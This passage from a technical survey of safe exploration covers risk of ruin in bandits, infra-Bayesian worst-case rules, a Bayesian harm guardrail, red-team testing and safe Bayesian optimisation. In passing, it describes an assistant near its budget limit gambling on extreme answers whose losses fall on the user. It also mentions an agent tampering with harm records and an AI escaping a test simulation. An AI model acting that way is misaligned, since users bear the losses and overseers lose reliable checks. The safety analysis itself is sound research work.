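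The experiment has three arms, a starting budget of 9 and 20,000 rounds. If rewards are −1, 0 or 1 and an agent always pulls the same arm, its chance of ever being ruined is the smaller of 1 and (P(−1)/P(1))^B, where B is the starting budget.

| | Pays −1 | Pays 0 | Pays 1 | Mean | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 13% |
| Arm 2 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
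| Arm 3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.20 | certain |

Arm 1 earns the most, but Arm 2 is much safer. Someone who knew these numbers would start with Arm 2 and switch to Arm 1 once the budget was large enough. Switching at a budget of 30, for example, brings the total risk of ruin to about 0.3% and reduces the reward by only about 21.

An agent that doesn't know the numbers has to spend some of its budget finding out. Riou and colleagues' solution is to give each arm a share and stop pulling an arm when its losses have used that share up. The agent is ruined only if every arm exhausts its share, so its probability of ruin is the product of the separate probabilities. With a share of 3 per arm, that is

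0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1 = 0.064.

They prove that no policy can improve on this product for some sets of arms without exceeding it for others. The rule can be too cautious, since a few early losses may make the agent abandon a good arm for the rest of the game. Their final algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, therefore starts exploring again with larger shares each time the agent has earned enough. It is Pareto-optimal if the designer knows the number of rounds in advance. They prove this for rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and conjecture it for other bounded rewards.

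In 200 simulated games, this algorithm was ruined in 4.5% and the version without restarts in 5.5%, both close to the calculated 6.4%. UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, was ruined in 10%, and Thompson sampling in 30%. The difference between this algorithm and UCB is weak evidence by itself, since it is only nine ruined games against 20, but the difference for Thompson sampling is too large to be chance.

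None of this protects the agent in the running example if its budget is 900. The method works because each loss is small compared with the budget, so the agent can observe several losses from a bad arm before it is ruined. A loss of 1,000 exceeds the whole budget, so dividing the budget into shares doesn't help. An assessment of a real system should therefore check how many of its worst losses the system could absorb. If it couldn't absorb even one, the survival bandit reduces to the absorbing problem.

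A budget also changes how an agent acts even when it knows all the odds. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* that such an agent ignores the risk of ruin when its budget is large. When its budget is small, it plays safe if the game has long to run, but gambles near the end because it can't lose more than it has left. They call this limited liability.

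One example is an assistant whose user will leave if satisfaction falls to zero. A moderate answer gains 10 points of satisfaction with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average gain of 7. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5. In the last round, with 10 points left, the assistant can lose only 10 either way. Its average gain is then 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the extreme one, so it gives the extreme answer. If that answer fails, the user bears the rest of the loss.

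The same thing happens with the trap arm. In the last round, an agent with budget b that is certain of the danger expects 0.7 − 0.01b from the trap arm and 0.3 from the other, so it takes the trap arm if b is below 40. Raising the loss from 1,000 to a million makes no difference, because the agent still counts only b of it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalties don't work in this situation and that the designer has to reward a safer alternative instead. An explicit penalty for reaching the final state therefore deters the agent only if the budget doesn't cap that penalty too.

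### Whether something is a trap depends on the list of worlds

Kosoy has pointed out a limit to what the Heaven-or-Hell proof establishes. Suppose action A leads to Heaven with probability 70% and to Hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If the randomness is within a single world, A is the better choice, and an agent that takes it has no regret even if it ends up in Hell.

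We can also describe the same situation as a set of worlds in which each action has a fixed result. In some of these worlds, A leads to Hell and B to Heaven, and in others it is the reverse. The proof now applies, so no policy has low regret in all of these worlds. But the agent should still choose A, and it still has a 30% chance of Hell. A Bayesian agent makes the same choice under both descriptions, because it uses only the overall probabilities.

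The proof is still valid, but it shows only that no policy does well in every world on the list. A given prior can still have a best policy. For example, an agent that gives World 1 a probability of 0.9 should choose A, with an expected regret of 0.1T.

The trap bandit shows the drawback of this view. We can average its safe and risky worlds into one, weighting them by the agent's risk belief of 0.01. In that averaged world, 100 pulls of the higher-reward arm carry a 0.6% chance of catastrophe, pulling it is the best policy, and there is no trap. But when 99% of the worlds are actually risky, as in Aryal and colleagues' experiment, the policy that is optimal under the agent's prior has about a 63% chance of causing catastrophe.

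Kosoy concludes that nobody can realistically promise an agent that copes with every trap, but that a designer can aim for one that acts optimally given the designer's own beliefs. When the first catastrophe is final, those beliefs have to be good enough before the agent pulls its first arm.

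## Choosing a cautious prior or planning for the worst plausible world

A designer can make an agent cautious before its first pull by giving the danger more weight in the prior, or by having the agent choose the action that does best in the worst world it considers plausible. Either method stops the agent from pulling the trap arm in the running example, but also from pulling the better arm in a safe world. The designer still has to decide which dangers to take seriously, and can't use the agent's own data to settle that in advance.

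### Putting more weight on the danger

A greedy Bayesian agent avoids the higher-paying arm once its risk belief is above 0.04, so starting it at 0.05 instead of 0.01 is enough to keep it off that arm. Like the fearful agent, it then loses 0.4 per round in a safe world and never finds out that it was wrong.

The model has to contain the loss at its full size as well. A greedy agent compares the reward gap of 0.4 with α × p × L, the expected loss per pull. Suppose the risk belief stays at 0.01, but the agent splits it equally between a loss of 1,000 and a loss of 10,000. The average loss is then 5,500, and the expected loss per pull is

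0.01 × 0.01 × 5,500 = 0.55,

so the agent avoids the arm without any increase in its risk belief.

The drawback of this sensitivity is that an agent whose model has no limit on losses bases its choices on the part of the prior that its designer had the least evidence for. If the possible loss is a billion, for example, the threshold falls to one in 25 million, and nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of such a loss from an unfamiliar action is above or below that figure.

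The best justification for a starting belief of 5% is a record of similar cases. If two of 30 comparable machines had turned out to be dangerous, a belief of about 7% would be easy to defend. Without such a record, the designer can at least calculate the break-even point, which was about 6% of worlds in the 100-round comparison of cautious and confident agents. But someone still has to judge whether risky worlds are more common than that.

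Treating every untried action as possibly disastrous avoids this judgement, but it can keep an agent on whichever arm it happened to try first. Suppose the agent gives each arm, separately, a 10% chance of carrying the trap's 1% risk. At first both arms have the same expected loss of 1 per pull, so the agent picks the one it thinks has the higher average reward. After 300 pulls of that arm without a catastrophe, its belief that the arm is dangerous has dropped to about 0.5%, while the untried arm is still at 10%. The untried arm's average reward would now have to be about 0.95 higher to make it worth trying. If the familiar arm averages 0.3, that is impossible, because no arm can average more than 1, so the agent stays where it is. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is an extreme version of this, in which the agent expects hell if it leaves an arbitrary policy.

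Putting extra prior weight on danger helps only if it makes some actions look more dangerous than others. It does in the trap bandit, because the danger is on the arm with the higher reward in every risky world the agent considers. The designer of a real system needs a similar reason to suspect one action more than another.

### Replacing the number with a set

*Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) argues against always having precise probabilities and considers when we should suspend judgement about which of two outcomes is more likely. The usual alternative to a single probability distribution is a set of them, an idea with a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014).

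Infra-Bayesianism builds a theory of learning and choice on such sets. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020), in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, start from the problem that the real world is too complex for any agent to have an exact description of it among its hypotheses. An agent may still learn some property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0". Its hypothesis is then the set of all distributions with that property, and it assumes nothing else about the world. They call whatever picks the worst member of the set "Murphy".

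The agent rates an action by its lower expectation, which is the smallest expected reward that any member of the set gives it. If the set contains the safe world and the risky world, the ratings in the running example are

higher-paying arm: min(0.7, −9.3) = −9.3

lower-paying arm: min(0.3, 0.3) = 0.3.

The agent takes the lower-paying arm. It needs no value for α.

At the start, the agent doesn't know which arm pays more. Aryal and colleagues have their agent use ordinary probabilities for that question and a set of probabilities only for the question of safety. Both arms then start with a lower expectation of −4.5, halfway between −9.3 and 0.3, and the agent picks one at random. If arm A returns 1, the probability that A is the higher-paying arm rises to 0.7. A's lower expectation falls to −6.42 and B's rises to −2.58, so the reward makes the agent switch to B.

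### Updating without forgetting the other branches

A set of distributions needs its own update rule. The obvious one is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately and then take the worst case again, but this can make an agent abandon a plan that it had good reason to choose. Diffractor and Kosoy show why with a coin game. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two worlds and has no probabilities for them:

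| | Coin shows heads, agent says "heads" | Coin shows heads, agent says "tails" | Coin shows tails, agent says "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the coin shows tails, saying "tails" is best in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, where the reward is then 0.5 whatever the agent says. The agent therefore only has to choose what to say when the coin shows heads. If it plans to say "heads", its expected reward is 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it plans to say "tails", its expected reward is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The second plan has the better worst case, 0.5 rather than 0.25.

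Now the coin shows heads. An agent that updates each world separately and forgets what it would have earned on tails sees a worst case of 0 for either answer, so it no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian agent remembers those earnings, which contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. It adds these amounts back before comparing worst cases, again gets 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", and says "tails" as planned.

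In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The pair gives a reward function f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b.

When the agent observes an event L, it restricts μ to the histories in which L happened. It adds the expected reward from all other histories to b, then rescales the whole set. If the agent has a single distribution instead of a set, this procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

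The offset doesn't change the choice in the 100-round trap bandit. Every plan does at least as well in the safe world as in the risky one, so the worst case is always the risky world. Evidence of safety has no effect either, unless it completely rules out the risky world.

### What the set adds and where it goes wrong

The main argument for sets concerns worlds that the agent can't describe. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. A Bayesian agent that assumes independent flips with an unknown bias never learns the pattern. At the end of each long run, it assigns a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that won't appear in the next run.

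Her second example is a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each has a 50% chance of a "yes" answer, and a player wins $1.10 for a correct bet and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his own bets have no influence on the truth, thinks this is a good bet. But he would answer both questions correctly only a quarter of the time. Omega can ask him one he gets wrong in the other three quarters, so his average result is

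0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, considers a set of hypotheses that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Each possible bet is a losing one under at least one of these hypotheses, so she declines to play and loses nothing.

The trap bandit has nothing like Omega, since the world is fixed before the first pull and doesn't respond to the agent. The test results showed that the infra-Bayesian agent acts like a very pessimistic Bayesian here. But its designer only has to defend the claim that a risky world is possible, not an estimate of how likely it is.

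An example from Aryal and colleagues shows the same strength and weakness. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second arm, which guarantees at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent must first choose a prior over these ranges, though Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior leads to the same arm. The infra-Bayesian agent won't switch no matter how often the first arm does better, since an adversary could be making that arm look attractive. If there is no adversary, the agent loses reward by not switching.

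The worst-case rule loses a lot when the game is long and the catastrophe is recoverable. Over a million rounds of the trap bandit, it would give up 400,000 in a safe world to avoid an expected loss of 960 in a risky one.

The agent's choice also depends heavily on which worlds are in the set. Suppose a cautious designer adds a third world in which both arms carry the 1% risk of losing 1,000. The lower-paying arm now has a worst case of 0.3 − 10 = −9.7, while the higher-paying arm's is still −9.3, so the agent chooses the trap arm. The shared danger wouldn't change a Bayesian agent's choice, because it doesn't affect the difference between the arms' expected payoffs.

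A discussion below Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction raises the same issue with a meteor that might kill an agent whichever arm it pulls. If the agent gives the meteor hypothesis an ordinary probability of 5%, the hypothesis has almost no influence on its choice, because all actions score about equally badly under it. If the hypothesis is instead in the agent's set of hypotheses without a probability, the agent plans for the meteor and may spend its time saying goodbye.

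Probabilities and sets can be combined in this way for the trap arm too. Let w be the probability of a hypothesis under which the arm might be either safe or a trap, and 1 − w the probability that it is definitely safe. Its lower expectation is then

(1 − w) × 0.7 + w × (−9.3),

which drops below 0.3 when w exceeds 0.04. The agent can once again respond to evidence, but the designer is back to choosing a number on the right side of 0.04.

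In an online exchange with a researcher who had proved results about a pessimistic agent, Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as roughly orthogonal to avoiding traps. Kosoy argued that this kind of pessimism avoids traps but assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, while infra-Bayesianism removes that assumption and does little about traps. The researcher replied that the two methods choose actions in a similar way despite their different theorems, and Kosoy agreed that it might be possible to merge them. The trap bandit results fit Kosoy's description, since what protects the agent there is the worst-case rule together with a set that happens to include the right danger.

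### What the new regret bounds promise

Recent theorems about learning with sets might look like a guarantee against traps, but they aren't one. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a bandit in which each hypothesis gives every arm a set of possible reward distributions. An adversary may pick a different member of the set each round. The learner's regret is

R(T) = T × V\* − (expected total reward),

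where V\* is the best worst-case mean reward under the true hypothesis. The learner has to match what someone could guarantee by knowing the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds that grow with √T, up to logarithmic factors, for linear bandits of this kind and for reinforcement learning with a finite number of states. The best earlier bound for the reinforcement learning problem grew with T^(2/3). The paper's method can take an impractical amount of computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm with √T regret for a case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. (The AI model GPT-6 Astra improved the original T^(2/3) bound to √T.) Several small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes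 with a simplex, make it NP-hard.

The effect of such a bound on the trap bandit depends on how the designer formulates the problem. If the safe and risky worlds are members of one set, V\* is 0.3, so an agent that always takes the lower-paying arm has zero regret, even in a safe world where it could earn 0.7. If they are two separate hypotheses, V\* is 0.7 in the safe world, and an agent with low regret has to try the higher-paying arm. If the catastrophe is permanent, only the first formulation protects the agent, and it does so by removing any reward for learning that the higher-paying arm is safe.

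The algorithms are optimistic. The simpler one in Kosoy and Pathak keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each arm and plays the arm with the best worst case under that estimate. The estimate starts out too narrow and expands when the agent sees something outside it. If the estimate contains no possible outcome for an arm, the agent plays that arm to learn more. This is sensible when the agent can recover from mistakes, but it also leads the agent to try unfamiliar arms that could be catastrophic.

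The bounds also grow with the range of rewards, which is 1,001 in the running example. With 100 rounds, the simpler algorithm would commit to an arm for blocks of 22 rounds. If it still has something to learn during a block, its regret analysis allows for losing the full range in every round, or about 22,000 over the block.

### A guardrail that checks every plausible theory

Another option is to check each action before the agent takes it, leaving its goals and beliefs alone. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to taking advice from a committee of wise people when one of them has the correct theory of the world but nobody knows which one. Following the majority could be fatal if the correct member is in the minority, so the safe approach is to listen to whichever credible member predicts the most harm.

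Their guardrail does this with theories in place of people. Call its tolerance κ. (Bengio and colleagues write it as α, which already stands for the risk belief.) For each proposed action, the guardrail follows these steps:

1. Rank the theories by their posterior probability.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least κ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
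3. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives for the action.
4. Reject the action if that probability is above a limit C.

The misled agent in the running example has a risk belief of 0.01. Suppose κ is 0.0004 and C is 0.5%. If the guardrail averaged over the theories, it would estimate the chance of catastrophe at 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01% per pull, and let the agent pull the trap arm. Instead, it keeps the risky world and uses that world's prediction of 1%, which exceeds C, so it rejects the pull. The guardrail can therefore correct for a prior that gives the danger too little weight. It requires a definition of harm, but not the size of the loss.

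The guarantee is as follows. Let P(truth) be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

κ < δ × P(truth),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is never higher than the highest prediction among the theories that the guardrail keeps. This holds for every action and at every point in time, even if the data aren't independent.

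The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior probability of the truth. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of this number never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever rises to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Otherwise, an investor could expect to profit by buying the stock and selling it if it reached that price. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the truth never falls below δ × P(truth), and a guardrail with κ smaller than δ × P(truth) never discards the truth.

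The tolerance κ has to be smaller than the prior weight of the truth because misleading evidence can lower the truth's posterior weight. Suppose P(truth) is 0.01 and the guardrail receives a log of quiet pulls that somebody else made in the same risky world. With κ = 0.02, it would discard the risky world before seeing any data. With κ = 0.005, it would do so after about 70 quiet pulls in a row, which happens about half the time. With κ just under 0.0005, the limit for δ = 5%, it would take about 300, which happens a little under 5% of the time, so the bound is almost exact in this example.

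Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't discard any theories. The bound is the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm for any theory, divided by δ × P(truth). In the running example this gives 0.0001 / 0.0005, or 20% per pull, although the true risk is 1%. For independent data from a fixed source, they show that the theory with the largest such product is enough for a bound. But that result holds only after an unknown amount of data, so it is little help before a first pull.

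### When the truth is missing from the list

All these bounds require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the result, points out that the guarantee is void otherwise and no weaker version holds. To check the condition for a system in the open world, somebody would have to verify that its model of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem.

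A theory that is right about the danger but wrong in other ways is an unreliable substitute. The earlier comparison between the bad-arm model, which had the correct catastrophe rate, and the freak-accident model shows why. Suppose the guardrail starts with a 50% probability for each and receives a log of typical pulls. After about 160 pulls, including one or two catastrophes, the bad-arm model's probability drops below a tolerance of 0.0005. The guardrail then estimates the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% per pull and approves the trap arm.

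Bengio and colleagues give a simpler case in which the posterior never settles. A coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails. Its belief swings infinitely often between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

Records of harm can also be faulty. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the system records harm. While the records are accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well, and a guardrail with a small enough tolerance keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a recording failure, however, the evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong. The learner that stores −1000 as 0 has this failure from the start.

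### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each present or absent. A hidden list of the same length determines which features add to the reward, and every reward includes random noise. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists. The bandit explodes if a single reward is above a threshold, which they set at roughly the average reward of the best arm. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the bandit explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

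As in the trap bandit, the arms that give the highest rewards are the most dangerous. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and compared the results with those of a "cheating" guardrail that has access to the true hidden list.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Near zero for small C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averaging over theories | Zero for small C, frequent for larger C | Generally lower than with cheating |
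| Worst kept theory, κ near 1 | Frequent, since it rejects few actions | Higher up to a point, then lower at C = 0.1 because of early deaths |
| Worst kept theory, middling κ | Similar to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to averaging |
| Worst kept theory, κ near 0 | Low, even for larger C | Low, since it rejects almost everything |

A limit of C = 0.1 is unsafe even for an agent with perfect knowledge, because the limit applies to each step. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%. To keep that chance at 5%, C would have to be about 0.002.

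The tolerance is harder to choose. Each hidden list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5% requires κ to be below about 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail rejects almost everything. With κ above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without rejections, the guardrail still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires. But with a large κ, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Its overestimates were mostly for less dangerous actions, where they matter less.

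The experiment shows how caution trades off against reward when the prior is right. The hidden list is equally likely to be any of the 1,024, and the agent's prior matches this exactly, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of wrong prior that keeps an agent pulling the catastrophic arm in a trap bandit. Ordinary rewards are also much more informative about the danger here than in the trap bandit, because an arm with a high average reward is more likely to exceed the threshold.

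### Choosing how cautious to be

The designer of a guardrail can start with the acceptable risk for the whole period of use. A 5% limit over 100 pulls allows about 0.05% per pull, which is the value for C. The tolerance κ should be δ times the lowest plausible prior probability of the true theory. If the guardrail then rejects nearly everything, raising κ until the system becomes useful would lose the guarantee. It is better to improve the list of theories so that the true one starts with a higher prior probability.

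With either a cautious prior or a worst-case rule, the most important question is still whether the system can survive a catastrophe. If it can't, the designer may reasonably accept a steady loss of reward, but should calculate that loss in advance.

We can compare settings by how much evidence of safety it would take to change the agent's choice. Suppose an inspector reports that the higher-reward arm is safe. The table shows how many times as likely that report must be in a safe world as in a risky one before the agent pulls the arm or the guardrail allows it.

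| Setting | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Greedy agent, risk belief 0.05 | 1.3 |
| Greedy agent, risk belief 0.5 | 24 |
| Greedy agent, risk belief 0.99 | about 2,400 |
| Guardrail, risky world at 0.01, κ = 0.005 | 2 |
| Guardrail, risky world at 0.01, κ = 0.0005 | 20 |
| Infra-Bayesian agent, both worlds in one set | no finite amount |

If the best available inspection is 50 times likelier to pass a safe arm than a dangerous one, both an agent that starts at 0.99 and the infra-Bayesian agent will ignore it, so paying for it would be pointless. At the other extreme, an agent with a setting of 1.3 will pull the arm after almost any favourable report.

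The designer can also test for too much caution by running the agent in simulated worlds known to be safe and measuring how much reward it misses, or by proposing harmless actions to the guardrail and counting the rejections. The log should record which theory caused each rejection and how probable that theory was. If one very improbable theory causes most of the rejections, the guardrail is probably reacting to a flaw in its list of theories. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit such overcaution, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help, as in Cohen and Hutter's work on a pessimistic agent.

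## Establishing that an arm is safe before pulling it

A cautious agent rejects even a good arm until someone shows that it is safe. Testing the arm by pulling it doesn't work when catastrophes are rare and severe, because the test can cause the harm it is supposed to rule out. The alternatives replace some or all of the testing with outside knowledge, such as a list of likely failures or a limit on how quickly danger can increase. If that knowledge is wrong, the agent can be as confidently mistaken as one with a bad prior.

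### How many quiet pulls would be enough

The better-paying arm in the running example is worth pulling only if its chance of catastrophe per pull is below 0.4 / 1000 = 0.0004. Suppose we know nothing else about that chance, p, and want to establish by trial that it is low enough. An arm with risk p gets through n pulls without a catastrophe with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that n quiet pulls leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

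(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is about p = 3/n.

By the rule of three, we need about 7,500 pulls without a catastrophe, or 75 full games of 100 rounds, to conclude with 95% confidence that p, the chance of catastrophe per pull, is at most 0.0004. If the arm is the trap arm, with p = 0.01, that many pulls would cause about 75 catastrophes. A tester who stopped at the first catastrophe would cause only one, after 100 pulls on average, but stopping then doesn't help if the catastrophe is final.

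The trial also rejects good arms. An arm with p = 0.0002 has a mean reward of 0.5, well above the other arm's 0.3, but has a 78% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in 7,500 pulls.

Establishing that an arm is safe takes roughly three times the loss divided by the reward gap in pulls without a catastrophe. For a loss of a million, that is 7.5 million pulls. A single game of 100 rounds without a catastrophe rules out only risks above about 3% per pull, so the arm could plausibly still be a trap.

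The Bayesian agents in earlier sections needed far fewer pulls because they assumed that p was either 0 or 0.01. About 300 pulls without a catastrophe rule out p = 0.01 at the same level of confidence. But an arm with p = 0.001, which is still a bad choice because its mean is −0.3, would pass that shorter test about three times in four.

### Testing with failures that a red team supplies

A trial does no damage if the catastrophes in it aren't real. *Online Learning 2*, an Alignment Forum post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, divides learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the learner may choose catastrophic arms, because its choices are simulated or human overseers only evaluate them. In the deployment phase, it must settle on one arm that almost always avoids catastrophe.

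Simulation alone doesn't shorten the trial. If one ordinary input in 10,000 leads to catastrophe, the learner still needs tens of thousands of simulated inputs to be reasonably sure of meeting one that does. The post therefore adds a tester, or red team, who supplies inputs that seem likely to cause a catastrophe.

The tester's guesses needn't be accurate, but they must contain what the post calls a "grain of truth". Let q(x) be the share of an arm's catastrophes that come from input x, and let q̂(x) be the probability that the tester supplies x. The assumption is that for some known constant a,

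q̂(x) ≥ q(x) / a

for every input and every arm. Suppose, for example, that all the trap arm's catastrophes happen in one rare kind of weather. A tester who includes that weather in a tenth of the test cases satisfies the assumption for this arm with a = 10.

If an arm always fails on its dangerous inputs, each test case has at least a 1/a chance of exposing it, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use. With a = 10, 29 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the arm has no such inputs. An ordinary trial needed 7,500 pulls for the same confidence in a weaker claim.

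The learner also has to weigh risk against reward. It multiplies each failure by how common the input is in deployment, relative to how often the tester supplies it, so that an arm doesn't look worse merely because the tester concentrates on bad weather. It also caps the penalty from any one test at a(b + ε), where b is the largest ordinary reward and ε is the acceptable gap from the best arm. The cap is high enough that an arm with an unacceptable risk still scores worse than a safe one. With K arms and a permitted failure probability of δ, the number of exploration steps needed is

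N = Θ(K × (b + a(b + ε))² × ln(1/δ) / ε²),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Without the tester, the expression in the outer brackets would be b plus the size of the loss. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, a = 10 and a loss of 1,000, it falls from 1,001 to 12. Since the expression is squared, the learner needs about 7,000 times fewer steps, and making the loss larger doesn't increase the number. (According to a comment below the post, the square on a is almost certainly avoidable.)

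The result also requires at least one arm with no risk. A sequel drops the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the inputs. In each round, the learner either has its choice checked and earns nothing, or acts on it unchecked. If its estimates of how often to check are never too low and not too high in total, its regret and its number of checks over T rounds both grow in proportion to T^(5/6), again regardless of the size of the loss. This improvement is slow enough that, ignoring constants, the learner would still check about a tenth of its choices over a million rounds.

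The method's weak point is that the tester may not think of every kind of dangerous input. If the tester never supplies one kind, no finite value of a satisfies the assumption, and an arm that fails only on that kind of input passes every test. The tester has then repeated the agent's original mistake of giving the true danger zero weight. The post acknowledges that it may be very hard to find guesses with a grain of truth for every arm. It also warns that the method fails if the AI system can escape the simulation. In the trap bandit as published, each catastrophe is pure chance, so the tester has no input to choose.

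### Growing a region that is known to be safe

Sometimes nobody has a good enough simulator, and the system has to learn in the real world. Safe Bayesian optimisation does this for systems with adjustable settings, such as a robot's controller or a medical treatment. It relies on similar settings having similar effects. Its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, dates from 2015. It starts from a few settings that are known to be safe, and each trial returns a noisy score that must stay above a limit h. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x already in the safe region satisfies

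ℓ(x) − s × d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is a lower bound on the score at x, d is the distance between the settings, and s is the steepest rate at which the score can change. SafeOpt then tests the setting it is most uncertain about, among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe region.

In the original algorithm, ℓ comes from a statistical model of the whole function. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, propose a simpler rule, in which ℓ is the measured score minus the largest possible measurement error. One step of it can be worked by hand. Suppose a machine has speed settings from 0 to 10, and the score is the number of degrees by which it stays below a damaging temperature, so h = 0. Setting 2 is known to be safe. The agent measures a score of 3.0 there, with an error of at most 0.2, and assumes that the score changes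 by at most 1 per unit of speed. A higher setting is then safe if

3.0 − 0.2 − 1 × (x′ − 2) ≥ 0,

which holds up to setting 4.8. If the agent next tries 4.5 and measures 1.0, the same calculation extends the safe region to 5.3.

Suppose the score really falls by 1.5 per unit. At setting 4.8, it is 3.0 − 1.5 × 2.8 = −1.2, and the machine is damaged at a setting the agent had classed as safe. With the correct slope, the agent would have stopped at about 3.9, where the score is still positive. The first measurement fits both slopes, so the agent can't use it to detect the error. An agent that went up in small steps would have measured about 1.5 at setting 3 and could have noticed that its slope limit was wrong, although small steps don't help if the score drops abruptly.

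Fiedler and colleagues measured how much such errors matter in the original algorithm. Its lower bound depends on a number called the norm, which limits how complicated the function can be. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function under different assumptions:

| How the lower bound was set | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Proper formula, correct norm | 0 |
| Proper formula, norm set too low at 2.5 | 1,338 |
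| Common shortcut (two standard deviations) | 2,862 |

With the proper formula, the algorithm was supposed to fail in at most 1% of runs, or about 100, but it failed in 13% when the norm was set too low. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation used some shortcut, and they see no practical way to determine the norm for a real system. Their simpler rule needs only the limits on slope and error, which an engineer can at least interpret. If both limits are right, it never tries an unsafe setting.

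The slope limit still has to come from outside the agent's own testing, because the tests have to be safe already. Choosing a very high limit to be careful can stop exploration altogether. With a limit of 50 per unit, the agent in the example could move only 0.056 beyond setting 2. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) reports the same problem with SafeOpt, whose worst-case slope is typically so large that the safe region can't expand.

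Even with the right slope, the agent may miss the best setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that the aim is to find the best point in the largest safe region reachable from the starting point. If settings 6 and 7 were dangerous, the agent would never reach settings 8 to 10, even if those were safe and excellent. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the same approach to an agent that moves between states, and uses the safety of visited states to judge their neighbours.

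The trap bandit has none of these advantages, because there is no meaningful distance between its two arms and a pull without a catastrophe doesn't show how close the agent came to one. If a designer used an arm's average reward as its safety score, the error limit would have to be about 991 to cover a catastrophe, which falls that far below the trap arm's mean of −9.3. A reward of 1 would then prove only that the mean is above −990. A real system needs a measurement that gets worse before a catastrophe, such as a temperature reading.

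### Keeping a way back

Another approach asks whether the agent can undo what it has done. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, allow an agent to explore only if it could probably return home. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random or fixed time, it can get back to its home state with probability at least δ. (Here a high δ is good, whereas elsewhere δ is the chance of failure.)

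The definition requires a single return policy that works across the worlds the agent considers possible. It isn't enough for each world to have a way back. If one of two doors leads home and the agent can't find out which before choosing, it may know that a way back exists and still get lost.

Averaging the possible worlds would also be a mistake. Suppose a door is either always open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the averaged world, each attempt has a 50% chance of opening the door, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get through eventually. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of never getting through.

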